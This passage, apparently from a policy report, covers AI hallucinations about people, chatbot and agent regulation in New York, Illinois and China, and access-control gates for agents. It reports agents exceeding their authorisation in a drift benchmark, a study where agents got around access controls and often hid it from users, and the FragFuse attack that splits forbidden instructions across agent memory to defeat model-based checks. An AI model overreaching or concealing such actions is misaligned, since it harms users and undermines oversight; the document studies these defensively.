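The best-known complaints from people named by ChatGPT concern false statements rather than revealed secrets. In April 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue for defamation. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had listed him among the people found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers said he had alerted the authorities. More than a year after his threat, users found that his name was among those ChatGPT blocked.

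A year later the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed another complaint, this time in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Fortune (2025) reported that when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison.

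Both complaints rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen once it could search the web, but noyb also wants OpenAI to fine-tune the model, because a better answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the false association. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen raises the more basic question of whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. In his view, that depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, and ChatGPT presented the murder story as fact.

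No European authority has decided either complaint, as far as the public record shows. In late November 2026 noyb still listed Holmen's case as pending, with no entry since June 2025, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. The Austrian complaint also went to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in late 2025. Italy had fined OpenAI €15 million over other alleged GDPR violations, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction, which had passed to Ireland before the Italian decision, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

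In May 2026, Canadian regulators concluded that OpenAI had trained its early models without valid consent and that, until recently, it had not assessed the accuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI can now block specific details about a public figure while leaving other public information available. This would be far better than banning the name, though the regulators don't say how OpenAI distinguishes namesakes. Namesakes are also a problem when people ask what the training data contains about them. According to the Office's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), if the person has a common name and nothing else ties the data to them, OpenAI confirms only whether the name appears.

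### Agents that read more than they need

An agent with tools can break privacy law before it writes anything, by opening records it has no reason to open. Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised a version of this problem on 4 December 2026, warning in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that when someone connects an agent to their private messages, the people who wrote to them are unlikely to know. Several companies had planned to train models on such messages but dropped their plans under pressure from the regulator.

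*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their authorisation when nobody is attacking them. It defines an agent's authorisation as a boundary with four parts: the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long its actions may persist. *Authorisation drift* occurs when at least one action crosses this boundary in pursuit of the user's own goal.

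Their benchmark has 648 simulated tasks in seven areas, from cloud computing to personal life. Each has a permitted route to the goal and, typically, six optional actions that would overstep. In one task, the user asks for a scheduling poll, a link to share, and the winning time once four people have voted, which requires only three tool calls. But the results also include fields such as "calendar_invite_recommended", and in one run Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sent calendar invitations in the user's name and saved a summary. It reported both actions and offered to post on Slack as well.

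The researchers ran 13 models. The table gives seven of them, and the drift rates of the other six lie between 12% and 55%.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
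| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

More capable models drifted more, but the tasks seldom required this overreach. For 86% of the tasks, at least one of the eight models succeeded without drifting. In another 5%, every successful run involved drift, and no model completed the remaining 8%. For the three models that drifted most often, a task that caused drift once did so in about 85% of attempts, so running the agent again would rarely help.

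Different kinds of drift tended to occur at different points in a run. Agents mostly collected excess data between 20% and 50% of the way through, widened the task or scheduled follow-ups at around 60% to 80%, and misused tools last. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the early calls that gather context and checking later whether the task is already finished.

The paper acknowledges that these rates don't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use. With six opportunities per task, an agent with an independent 10% chance of taking each one would drift in 47% of runs. The automated check also admitted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the highest rate in the table, did half of those trial runs, so the selection may have inflated its score.

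The paper says that the fields prompting the drift "carry no instruction and exert no external pressure". But the model that repaired rejected tasks was instructed to strengthen weak prompts, for instance with a field called "suggested_action". Many tasks also did not state the boundary, on the assumption that a sensible professional would know it. A human assistant might well send those calendar invitations too, but reading the voters' profiles, the most common overreach in the poll task, is harder to excuse.

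### From 150 provisions to a drift rate

To connect the drift with law, Cao and colleagues used a language model to extract every provision that could directly apply to an agent's actions from eleven legal instruments in four jurisdictions. The model treated numbered subparagraphs as separate provisions where each could stand alone, and left out definitions, procedure and provisions that only set penalties.

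| Jurisdiction | Instruments | Provisions extracted | Provisions matched to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | GDPR, AI Act, revised Product Liability Directive | 59 | 12 |
| Mainland China | Three laws on personal information, cybersecurity and data security; network data regulations; guidance on AI agents | 62 | 34 |
| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act, Computer Misuse Act | 15 | 6 |
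| Hong Kong | Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 150 | 58 |

They then dropped 20 provisions. Nineteen were from the AI Act, whose seemingly relevant articles bind only the providers or deployers of high-risk systems. The other was the Chinese guidance, which isn't binding. A second model assigned each of the benchmark's 3,911 possible oversteps to one or more categories, such as "data minimisation", and chose up to five provisions from those categories. About 65% of the oversteps ended up with at least one provision. The share was 99% for excess data but only 35% for misuse of tools.

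Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, came up most often for every model. It applied to 43% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. Of the drifting runs with any legal match, 93.5% matched provisions from more than one jurisdiction. This figure is high partly because the categories grouped equivalent provisions from different countries before the model chose among them.

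Cao and colleagues say that a match does not establish a violation. The GDPR applies only to personal data handled by organisations within its reach. A program checked that each cited provision existed and belonged to the right category, but it couldn't check whether a lawyer would apply the provision. The mapping is most useful for deciding which duties an agent's designer should worry about first, and data minimisation is the clear first choice.

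### Training models to disclose less

A more cautious agent can overstep less often simply because it does less, which makes it less useful. Cao and colleagues also ran four models in a framework where one stage plans the work and another carries it out. Drift by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 93% to 24%.

Training may offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* trained models to reason about whether a disclosure suits its context, using about 700 synthetic examples. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark with human annotations, inappropriate disclosures fell substantially and the models remained about as useful. The reward for this kind of training has to favor including the facts that the task needs as well as penalize revealing facts that should stay private,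 because a model trained only on the penalty would learn to send empty emails.

*It Takes Two* (2026) separates the two aims. A model learns from two teachers, one that favours completing the task and one that favours minimal disclosure. If *p*ᵢ is the student's probability for option *i*, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the teachers' probabilities, training reduces

Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *u*ᵢ) + Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *v*ᵢ)

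With equal weights, the minimum is where *p*ᵢ is proportional to √(*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ), so the student prefers whatever both teachers find acceptable. Take an email telling a colleague that Maria will miss a meeting, with invented probabilities:

| What the email adds | Task teacher | Privacy teacher | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her diagnosis | 70% | 1% | 14% |
| The day she returns | 25% | 50% | 60% |
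| Nothing | 5% | 49% | 26% |

The student mostly gives the return date, which is useful and harmless. The paper reports that this method consistently outperformed alternatives, including GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind Compliance Reasoner. The method is still a soft constraint, since the student in the example would disclose the diagnosis in one email out of seven, and only a much stricter privacy teacher would bring that rate close to zero.

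### What a tool gate can enforce

One of Baracaldo's examples of "Pretty Please" enforcement is a prompt telling an agent that assigns work to other agents never to share personal data. She doesn't object to including the instruction, since it may help the model plan, but it is only a request. She also cites a study in which agents met harmless errors such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs, the agents did something dangerous, such as getting around access controls, and in over half of those cases they didn't tell the user.

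A tool gate can enforce part of such a rule. Consider the receptionist at Maria's clinic, whose agent asks the records system for her phone number, her next appointment and her diagnosis. The gate identifies the receptionist from his login, not from anything the agent writes, and looks up what receptionists may read. The rule might be

Grant(*user*, *patient*, *field*) ⇔ *user* works at the patient's clinic ∧ *field* is on the list for the user's role

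The gate returns the phone number and the appointment but withholds the diagnosis, so the agent can't leak the diagnosis from the record, whatever anyone persuades it to do. Basing the decision on the receptionist's permissions also matters, because if the agent's account had access to everything, the receptionist could use the agent to read records that the clinic had closed to him.

The guarantee no longer holds if a language model makes the decision. Baracaldo describes an attack, FragFuse, that splits a forbidden instruction into harmless-looking pieces and stores them in the agent's memory. It defeated access rules written in prompts and three systems that used models to check the agent's actions. She notes another weakness in one of these systems, which consulted past actions labelled safe. An old approval may no longer be valid, for example if a nurse has since left the clinic.

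Strict gates can also do harm. If a patient arrives unconscious, a doctor who isn't on her care team may need her chart at once. Hospitals handle this with *break-the-glass* rules, which let the doctor override the normal refusal in narrowly defined circumstances. The system typically records the override for later review. An agent should not be able to use the override without the doctor's own confirmation, because an override that gets the job done faster is the kind of shortcut that agents took in the drift experiment.

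Gates can also help with data minimisation. A clinic could list the fields each task needs and allow access only to those, so an agent booking an appointment never receives the medical history. Someone has to write the lists, and an unusual task will need a field that nobody foresaw. Such lists would have prevented many of the oversteps in the drift experiment, because a program identified them by the tool's name and arguments, and a gate can apply the same test before the call goes through.

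### What a gate leaves open

Access controls on the records system can't stop an agent from disclosing a diagnosis it has already read for a lawful purpose. A separate filter on outgoing messages can attach a label such as "health data" to everything the agent has read and block labelled material from leaving the clinic. The filter can't determine which sentences the model based on the diagnosis, so to be safe it must label all the agent's later output. An agent that had read one chart would then be unable to email a supplier about printer paper. Starting each task with an empty context avoids most of this over-blocking.

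Access rules also largely leave out people other than the account holder. When a friend writes to Maria about his depression, a gate that applies her permissions will let her agent read the message because she is allowed to read it. But the friend chose to write to Maria, not to the company that runs her agent. This is the Irish regulator's concern, and a gate can't resolve it without information about what the friend would accept.

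Inference is the hardest case. The receptionist's agent can't read diagnoses, but it can infer one from a patient's appointment at the cancer unit every Tuesday. The law may protect that inference as strictly as the record itself. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could amount to processing sensitive data, because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A refusal can also reveal information, as with the suspicious activity reports. If "access denied" appears only for patients who have a psychiatric file, the message reveals that the file exists.

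Several answers that are harmless on their own can also reveal a private fact together. Suppose the bakery's personnel agent may report total sick days for groups of at least five people, but not for one person. A manager asks how many sick days the eight bakers took, and the agent answers 46. He then asks about the seven who work the early shift, everyone except Maria, and the agent answers 12. The gate allows both questions because both groups are large enough, but the manager can subtract one total from the other and learn that Maria was off sick for 34 days.

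The gate could refuse the second question if it kept a record of the first, but the manager might get one of the totals from a colleague or a printed report. Adding random noise to every total would hide Maria's figure if the noise were large enough to mask a difference of 34 days, but it would also make the totals less accurate. Neither remedy helps with the cancer unit, where the receptionist needs the exact appointment to do his job. The clinic can only instruct or train the agent not to mention what the appointment implies, and the receptionist can work it out for himself.

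## New York's rules on professional advice and companion chatbots

Unlike HIPAA and the tipping-off offence, two New York bills were written specifically for chatbots, and they are drafted very differently. Senate Bill S7263, which is not law, began as a single open standard for more than a dozen professions. Senate Bill S9051B lists twelve features that a chatbot may not have when it talks to a minor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

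### The imaginary human in S7263

As introduced in April 2025, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263* (2025) would prohibit companies from letting their chatbots give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime, or unlawful legal practice, if a natural person gave it. The crimes are practising a licensed profession, or using its title, without a licence. The professions include medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, social work, engineering and architecture (Reason, 2026), and a separate clause covers law.

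To apply this test, a court asks whether an unlicensed person who sent the chatbot's reply would have broken the licensing laws. S7263 would have turned Kolt's idea of holding agents to the legal standards for humans into a duty.

Whether a reply is allowed often depends on how closely it fits one person's situation. In 1967 New York's highest court let a nonlawyer keep selling a book about avoiding probate because a book for the general public doesn't advise anyone in particular. A chatbot usually answers one person about their own problem, so it has less of that protection.

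The first Assembly draft, from March 2025, went further. It banned "any medical or psychological advice", as well as responses that would be unlawful if a human gave them, according to the New York State Senate's page for *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025). The ban on medical advice would cover advice anyone may lawfully give, such as putting ice on a sprained ankle.

In May 2026 the New York State Senate replaced the "substantive response" wording. Under its *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), a company may not knowingly let its chatbot "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" in a way that would be unlawful for a person. Suppose a tenant in the Bronx finds that her landlord has changed the locks and asks a chatbot what to do.

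| Reply | Original S7263 | Rewritten S7263 |
|---|---|---|
| "Landlords in New York generally need a court order to evict a tenant." | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| "You've lived there for two years, so this lockout is illegal. File a petition in housing court today." | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| "I'm Daniel Ruiz, a New York attorney, and I'm taking your case." | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Neither version is in force. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the Senate sent the rewritten bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and LegiScan lists no Senate floor vote. The companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A6545C* (2025), has the same text. If neither house acts before the two-year session ends this December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills.

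The rewrite is much easier to turn into an output constraint because a filter mainly has to catch claims to be a practitioner, such as "as your doctor" or an invented licence number. A filter for the original would have to detect anything that counts as practice in every listed profession. The simpler filter could still miss a chatbot that the deployer has named "Dr Emma", because the name appears above the conversation and not in any reply.

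### Who pays, and why a notice is no defence

Both versions put liability on whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, and exempt outside developers who license their technology to that company. A legal aid group that licenses a model would be liable for the model's advice, but the model's developer would not. In Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), the lawyer Oliver Roberts objects that the developer often controls the model's training and safety measures. OpenAI would be liable for ChatGPT, which it runs itself, and exempt only where another company builds on its models, although Roberts gives ChatGPT as an example of an exempt model.

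The original let injured people sue for their losses, and for legal fees too if the violation was wilful. The rewrite drops that clause and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It also protects a company whose user deliberately gets around its safeguards or terms of service. A company with a good filter could use that defence, but perhaps so could one that had only a line in its terms telling users not to ask for a lawyer.

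Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine, but disclosure is not a defence under either version. In the original version, this follows from the purpose of licensing, which is to protect people from incompetence as well as deception. Someone who practises dentistry without a licence breaks the law even if he first tells the patient that he isn't a dentist.

In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, the Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, calls this strict liability for honest conduct. The objection is strong against the original version, under which an owner could be liable even if the chatbot never claimed a credential. It is much weaker against the rewritten version, where the clause mainly deals with a chatbot that claims to be a psychologist under a banner reading "AI assistant", because a distressed user may well believe the message over the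 banner.

### The information that people would lose

The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, argued that chatbots should face the same standard as a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice. She cited chatbots that gave users false medical licence numbers in Gonzalez (2026), *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*. She also wrote that people could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional, but the bill's text at the time contained no such condition. The Business Council pointed out the mismatch and asked for an impersonation test, which the Senate later adopted.

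Sateesh Nori, a former housing court attorney who helped build a chatbot for tenants, wrote in City Limits that more than two million New Yorkers a year go to civil court without a lawyer. He feared that the original bill would make legal aid groups shut down their tools or weaken them until they were useless, while companies selling AI to law firms could absorb the risk. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the bill was "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst". Likewise, someone who can't afford a doctor might lose a chatbot's explanation of her test results. Roberts and the Business Council added that the bill could cover tools used by professionals themselves, such as an AI assistant that helps doctors draft notes.

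The fear of over-blocking is plausible because the original bill would have let a tenant sue over bad advice but not over receiving no advice. The company would therefore lose almost nothing from a needless block, and it could set its filter's threshold close to zero.

A committee of the New York State Bar Association backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), but warned that an "omnibus approach" covering fields as different as optometry and architecture could chill legitimate uses of AI. It recommended a narrower bill that starts with the professions where mistakes do the most damage.

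Roberts also called the bill's imaginary human unworkable, since the rule on legal practice applies only to natural persons. This seems overstated, because courts already decide when an unlicensed human has practised law, and the bill would have them ask the same question about a chatbot's words. His complaint that the bill doesn't define "permit" is more serious, because a company can't tell whether it would be liable for every forbidden reply or only for those it carelessly failed to prevent.

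The rewritten bill addresses most of these objections, but it gives the state no case against a company whose chatbot says it is software and then tells a patient to take ten times the right dose. Other law may still apply. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer is relying on existing law to challenge a chatbot's legal help. Whether the rewritten bill covers the right cases depends on whether false credentials or bad answers do more harm, and neither Gonzalez nor Nori gives figures for how often chatbots' answers are wrong.

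### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois had already enacted the kind of single-profession law that the bar committee preferred. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in August 2025, aims to ensure that people seeking therapy get it from qualified professionals. OPEN MINDS's *Eyes on AI* reports that the legislature's vote was unanimous.

According to the official synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), nobody may provide or advertise therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for some supporting tasks. Baker Botts' *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy* gives scheduling, billing, record-keeping and organising referrals as examples, and distinguishes them from therapeutic interaction, which only the human may carry out.

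For a therapist's own software, this translates quite well into a tool gate. The agent can have access to the calendar and billing system but no tool for messaging patients about their treatment. This is harder to translate for a general assistant. If a man writes that he has slept badly since his divorce, "Try to get up at the same time every day" is ordinary advice, but ten evenings of questions about his marriage begin to look like therapy. The law also covers advertising, so a company could reduce its risk by no longer calling its app a therapist, even if the app's replies stayed the same.

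### The list in S9051B

New York's *Senate Bill S9051B* (2026) forbids companies to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. It defines these features in a list from (a) to (l), rather than by comparison with a hypothetical human. The list includes claims to be human, personal opinions, flattery, encouragement of secrecy, sexual content and anything that facilitates suicide or self-harm. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

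At the signing, Hochul read a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". (California relies more on risk assessments and independent audits.)

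Gluck's criticism shows that the rules in a list can still be imprecise. Feature (d) forbids "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either. "Well done!" is presumably acceptable after a child solves an equation but might be flattery in response to a poor essay, so a filter would have to assess the essay's quality. Feature (h) lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship. An engineer can at least use the list to identify twelve problems to work on.

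The law covers not only companion chatbots but any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in natural language, including general assistants. It exempts customer service chatbots only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. A bank that instructs its chatbot to discuss only banking may not qualify, because an instruction is a soft constraint that makes off-topic replies unlikely but not impossible. The bank could be sure of the exemption if it let the chatbot choose only from approved replies, but it would then have little need for a language model to write them.

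### Three features as tests

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo uses a general assistant for homework and conversation. Three of the features require tests that use very different amounts of text.

| Feature | Forbidden output, in short | What the test has to read |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggests that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Usually one sentence |
| (j) | Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from adults | One sentence, or the whole conversation |
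| (f) | Uses personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | Stored records and their dates |

A classifier can catch most violations of (a) from the reply alone. "I felt lonely while you were at school" violates it whatever came before. "Yes, of course" violates it only if the user has just asked whether the chatbot is a real person, so the classifier also needs the user's last message. "I'd love to help" is a figure of speech, but a cautious developer may train the model to avoid it anyway, with little loss. The wording also covers fictional characters. If the user asks the assistant to play Lady Macbeth to rehearse a scene, the reply arguably presents the chatbot as a human character. If so, the law itself forbids the reply, and blocking it isn't over-blocking as defined here.

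Feature (j) can appear in one sentence, such as "Don't tell your mother about our chats", or build up over several replies. For example, the user complains about her friends and the assistant agrees that they were unkind. Later it mentions that she can talk to it at any hour, and when she worries about Saturday's party, it says that nobody has to go to parties. None of these replies is clearly unlawful, and the last may be good advice, but together they could encourage her to isolate herself. The filter therefore needs to check the whole conversation, as it does for investment advice that accumulates over several turns.

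Feature (f) is mostly a matter of dates. Let *i* be a piece of information that the user supplied at time *t*ᵢ in session *s*ᵢ, and let *P*(*i*) mean that it concerns her health, well-being or personal life. At time *t* in session *s*, the chatbot may not use it if

*P*(*i*) ∧ (*t* − *t*ᵢ > 12 hours ∨ *s*ᵢ ≠ *s*)

where ∨ means "or". A filter on the reply can't enforce this reliably, because a recipe without peanuts might reflect an allergy she mentioned last week or might be chance. It is better to remove the old information from the model's context. The model then can't use it, just as the bank's agent couldn't reveal a report it had never seen. Someone still has to decide which facts are personal, and the safest choice is to delete everything from earlier sessions.

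With that choice, the assistant will forget the allergy. More seriously, if she writes on Monday that she wants to die and asks on Tuesday how many tablets are dangerous, the chatbot is not allowed to use Monday's message to recognise the risk, and the law makes no exception for this. Feature (i) forbids outputs that facilitate suicide, so the company has to refuse the question about tablets from anyone it treats as a minor, without using what it knows about this user.

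### What the law asks about age

All of these tests apply only if the company has to treat the user as a minor. It may offer the listed features to someone only if two conditions hold: it doesn't actually know that the person is under 18, and it has used a permitted method to establish that the person isn't a minor. If *U* means that an output has a listed feature, *K* that the company knows the user is a minor, and *D* that it has established adulthood by a permitted method, then

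Forbidden ⇔ *U* ∧ (*K* ∨ ¬*D*)

The user's true age doesn't appear in the formula. Until a check succeeds, *D* is false and the company must treat everyone as a child. (Read literally, the second condition is circular, because the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company already knows to be a minor. A court would presumably ignore this.)

Until more detailed regulations take effect, the company must offer more than one reasonable method of checking age, at least one of which either does not require government identification or keeps the user anonymous. It may accept a user's word alone that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must delete the data it collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep them.

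Suppose one method estimates age from a photograph, with normally distributed errors (standard deviation three years). The company treats anyone whose estimate is above a chosen cut-off as an adult. The table shows how often a user of each age would pass.

| True age | Passes with a cut-off of 18 | Passes with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% | 0.04% |
| 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 5% |
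| 30 | Almost 100% | 95% |

When a child passes as an adult, all twelve protections fail at once. If *a* is the probability that she passes and *f* is the share of forbidden outputs that the filters miss, the share that reaches her is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*

assuming that the company applies no such filters to adults. With a cut-off of 18 and filters that miss 2%, about 18% of forbidden outputs would reach 15-year-olds on average. Halving the filters' misses would only reduce this to about 17%, while raising the cut-off to 25 would reduce it to about 2%. The company might gain far more from a better age check than from better filters.

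With the higher cut-off, the burden falls on adults. In this example, 95% of 20-year-olds would get the children's version until they passed another check. That version couldn't give them an opinion, play a human character or remember last week's medical question, though the law allows all of this for adults. Some would show identification, but others would rather not tell a chatbot company who they are.

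A company breaks no rule by treating an adult as a child. It also stays within the law if a child passes a permitted age check, unless it later learns her age. She might write "I'm 15", or mention ninth-grade algebra, though a parent or teacher could equally mention that. As with tipping off, it is unclear whether a company "knows" something that only its model has processed. A careful company would run a classifier to detect such remarks and repeat the age check when one appears.

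### The vetoed warning and the First Amendment

On 20 November 2026, about three weeks after signing S9051B, Hochul vetoed a much milder bill. The bill, which had passed almost unanimously, would have required generative AI systems to display a notice that their output "may be inaccurate". Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both sponsors.

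A fixed notice is about the easiest rule in this field to implement, because a company can display it beside the chat window without involving the model. Hochul objected to the bill on legal grounds. She wrote that it took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and would have applied to artistic and expressive content that isn't meant to be factual, which might breach constitutional protections for speech. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had lobbied her on the bill. One sponsor, Clyde Vanel, hopes for a compromise next year. Four days after the veto, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, as Willard and Campbell (2026) discuss in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*.

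The First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid or compel speech, but it doesn't stop a company from limiting its own chatbot. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued in its request for a veto that courts have treated some compulsory warnings as "compelled speech" and accept them only when the science is beyond dispute. That overstates the law, because since 1985 the Supreme Court has allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they aren't too burdensome, and few people would dispute that AI makes mistakes. CCIA also objected to the word "inappropriate", which is closer to an opinion, but the amended version summarised in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025) mentions only inaccuracy. Hochul's point about scope is stronger, since a warning about accuracy makes little sense on a tool for writing novels.

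Bans on particular content usually face a harder test, under which the state must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. States have more room to regulate professional conduct, even when that incidentally affects speech, but in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category. The original S7263 would have been open to a First Amendment challenge because it restricted information and advice. A ban on falsely claiming to be a doctor is much safer, since states have long punished such deception.

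These tests apply only if a court accepts that a chatbot's output is protected speech. FIRE, a free-speech group challenging another New York law, quotes the Supreme Court's principle that the government may not alter a private speaker's "own editorial choices" in its *Supplemental Letter Brief regarding NetChoice decision* (2024). A developer could argue that training a model involves such choices. But nobody at the company chooses the individual sentences it produces, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech, in the early stages of a case about a teenager's death. Users may also have a right to receive information, which would help the tenant in the Bronx even if the chatbot has no rights.

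Protecting children gives New York a stronger case for S9051B, but courts could still reject it. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, even though the checks also burden adults. The ban on sexual content in feature (l) is therefore fairly likely to survive a challenge. Feature (c), which bars a chatbot from giving a 17-year-old its "personal opinions", looks more vulnerable, particularly if adults who fail an age check are also denied those opinions.

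The list has an advantage here over a single standard. S9051B provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so New York could lose feature (c) and keep the other eleven. A company that builds a separate test for each feature could switch off the test for opinions the same day. A company that had trained all twelve prohibitions into one model for minors would have to retrain it.

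## Audit evidence under Chinese, European and Californian rules

A company that builds a separate test for each of New York's twelve features still has to persuade someone outside the company that the tests work. China sets pass rates, the EU requires logs, and a new Californian law requires an independent auditor.

### Pass rates in China

The Chinese rules began as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard numbered *GB/T 45654-2025* that took effect on 1 November 2025. A vendor still listed it as valid in March 2026.

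The "T" marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law just by departing from it. But a company seeking to register a chatbot that could influence public opinion has good reason to meet the standard, because it supports that registration. Under the 2024 document, companies were to submit a safety assessment when they registered.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk |
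|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, obscenity | At least 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | At least 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | At least 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | At least 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | At least 20 |

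A company needs at least 2,000 questions covering these risks, updated monthly, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each risk in the second.

Two further sets of questions test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it must not refuse. The second set covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A cautious company would be most tempted to block these subjects entirely. The maker of a specialised chatbot may omit subjects outside its field from the second set, but should then add them to the first.

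| Questions | Smallest set | Smallest random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Should be refused | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Must not be refused | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a tester draws the request "Write a job advert that puts off nurses over 50". If the model writes the advert, the answer contains age discrimination and fails. The company passes this part if no more than 100 of 1,000 answers fail.

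The figures hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the 2025 standard keeps only the 90% rate in its main text and moves the sizes of the question sets and the two refusal rates to an appendix "for reference". The 2024 document let companies assess themselves if the legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal affairs signed the report. The 2025 standard does not require signatures, but it describes step by step how an evaluator should check each requirement. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition between Chinese AI companies.

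### What a Chinese pass leaves open

Ordinary users would see far fewer failures than the 10% rate on these questions, which are meant to provoke them. The rate also applies to the model's original output, before any further processing, so a company that relies on an external filter could pass or fail without anyone having tested the filter.

The single pass rate can also hide a complete failure on one legal rule. A set of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about privacy. A model that disclosed private information in response to all 20 could still pass with 99% if it answered the rest correctly. The result for those 20 questions would be more useful to a privacy regulator, although 20 is too few to show much.

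Companies can also prepare for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but doesn't require companies to keep a separate set for the final test. A model trained on the test questions may pass without having learned the rule behind them.

The limit on refusals is the best part of the standard, because it makes over-blocking a reason to fail. None of the experiments on HIPAA filters or the Penal Code had such a test. But the limit applies only to refusals, so a chatbot that responded to every question about Chinese history with the same approved paragraph would have a refusal rate of zero.

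### What a test without failures supports

Suppose our bank tests its advice filter on 2,000 drafts that contain forbidden advice, and the filter catches them all. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

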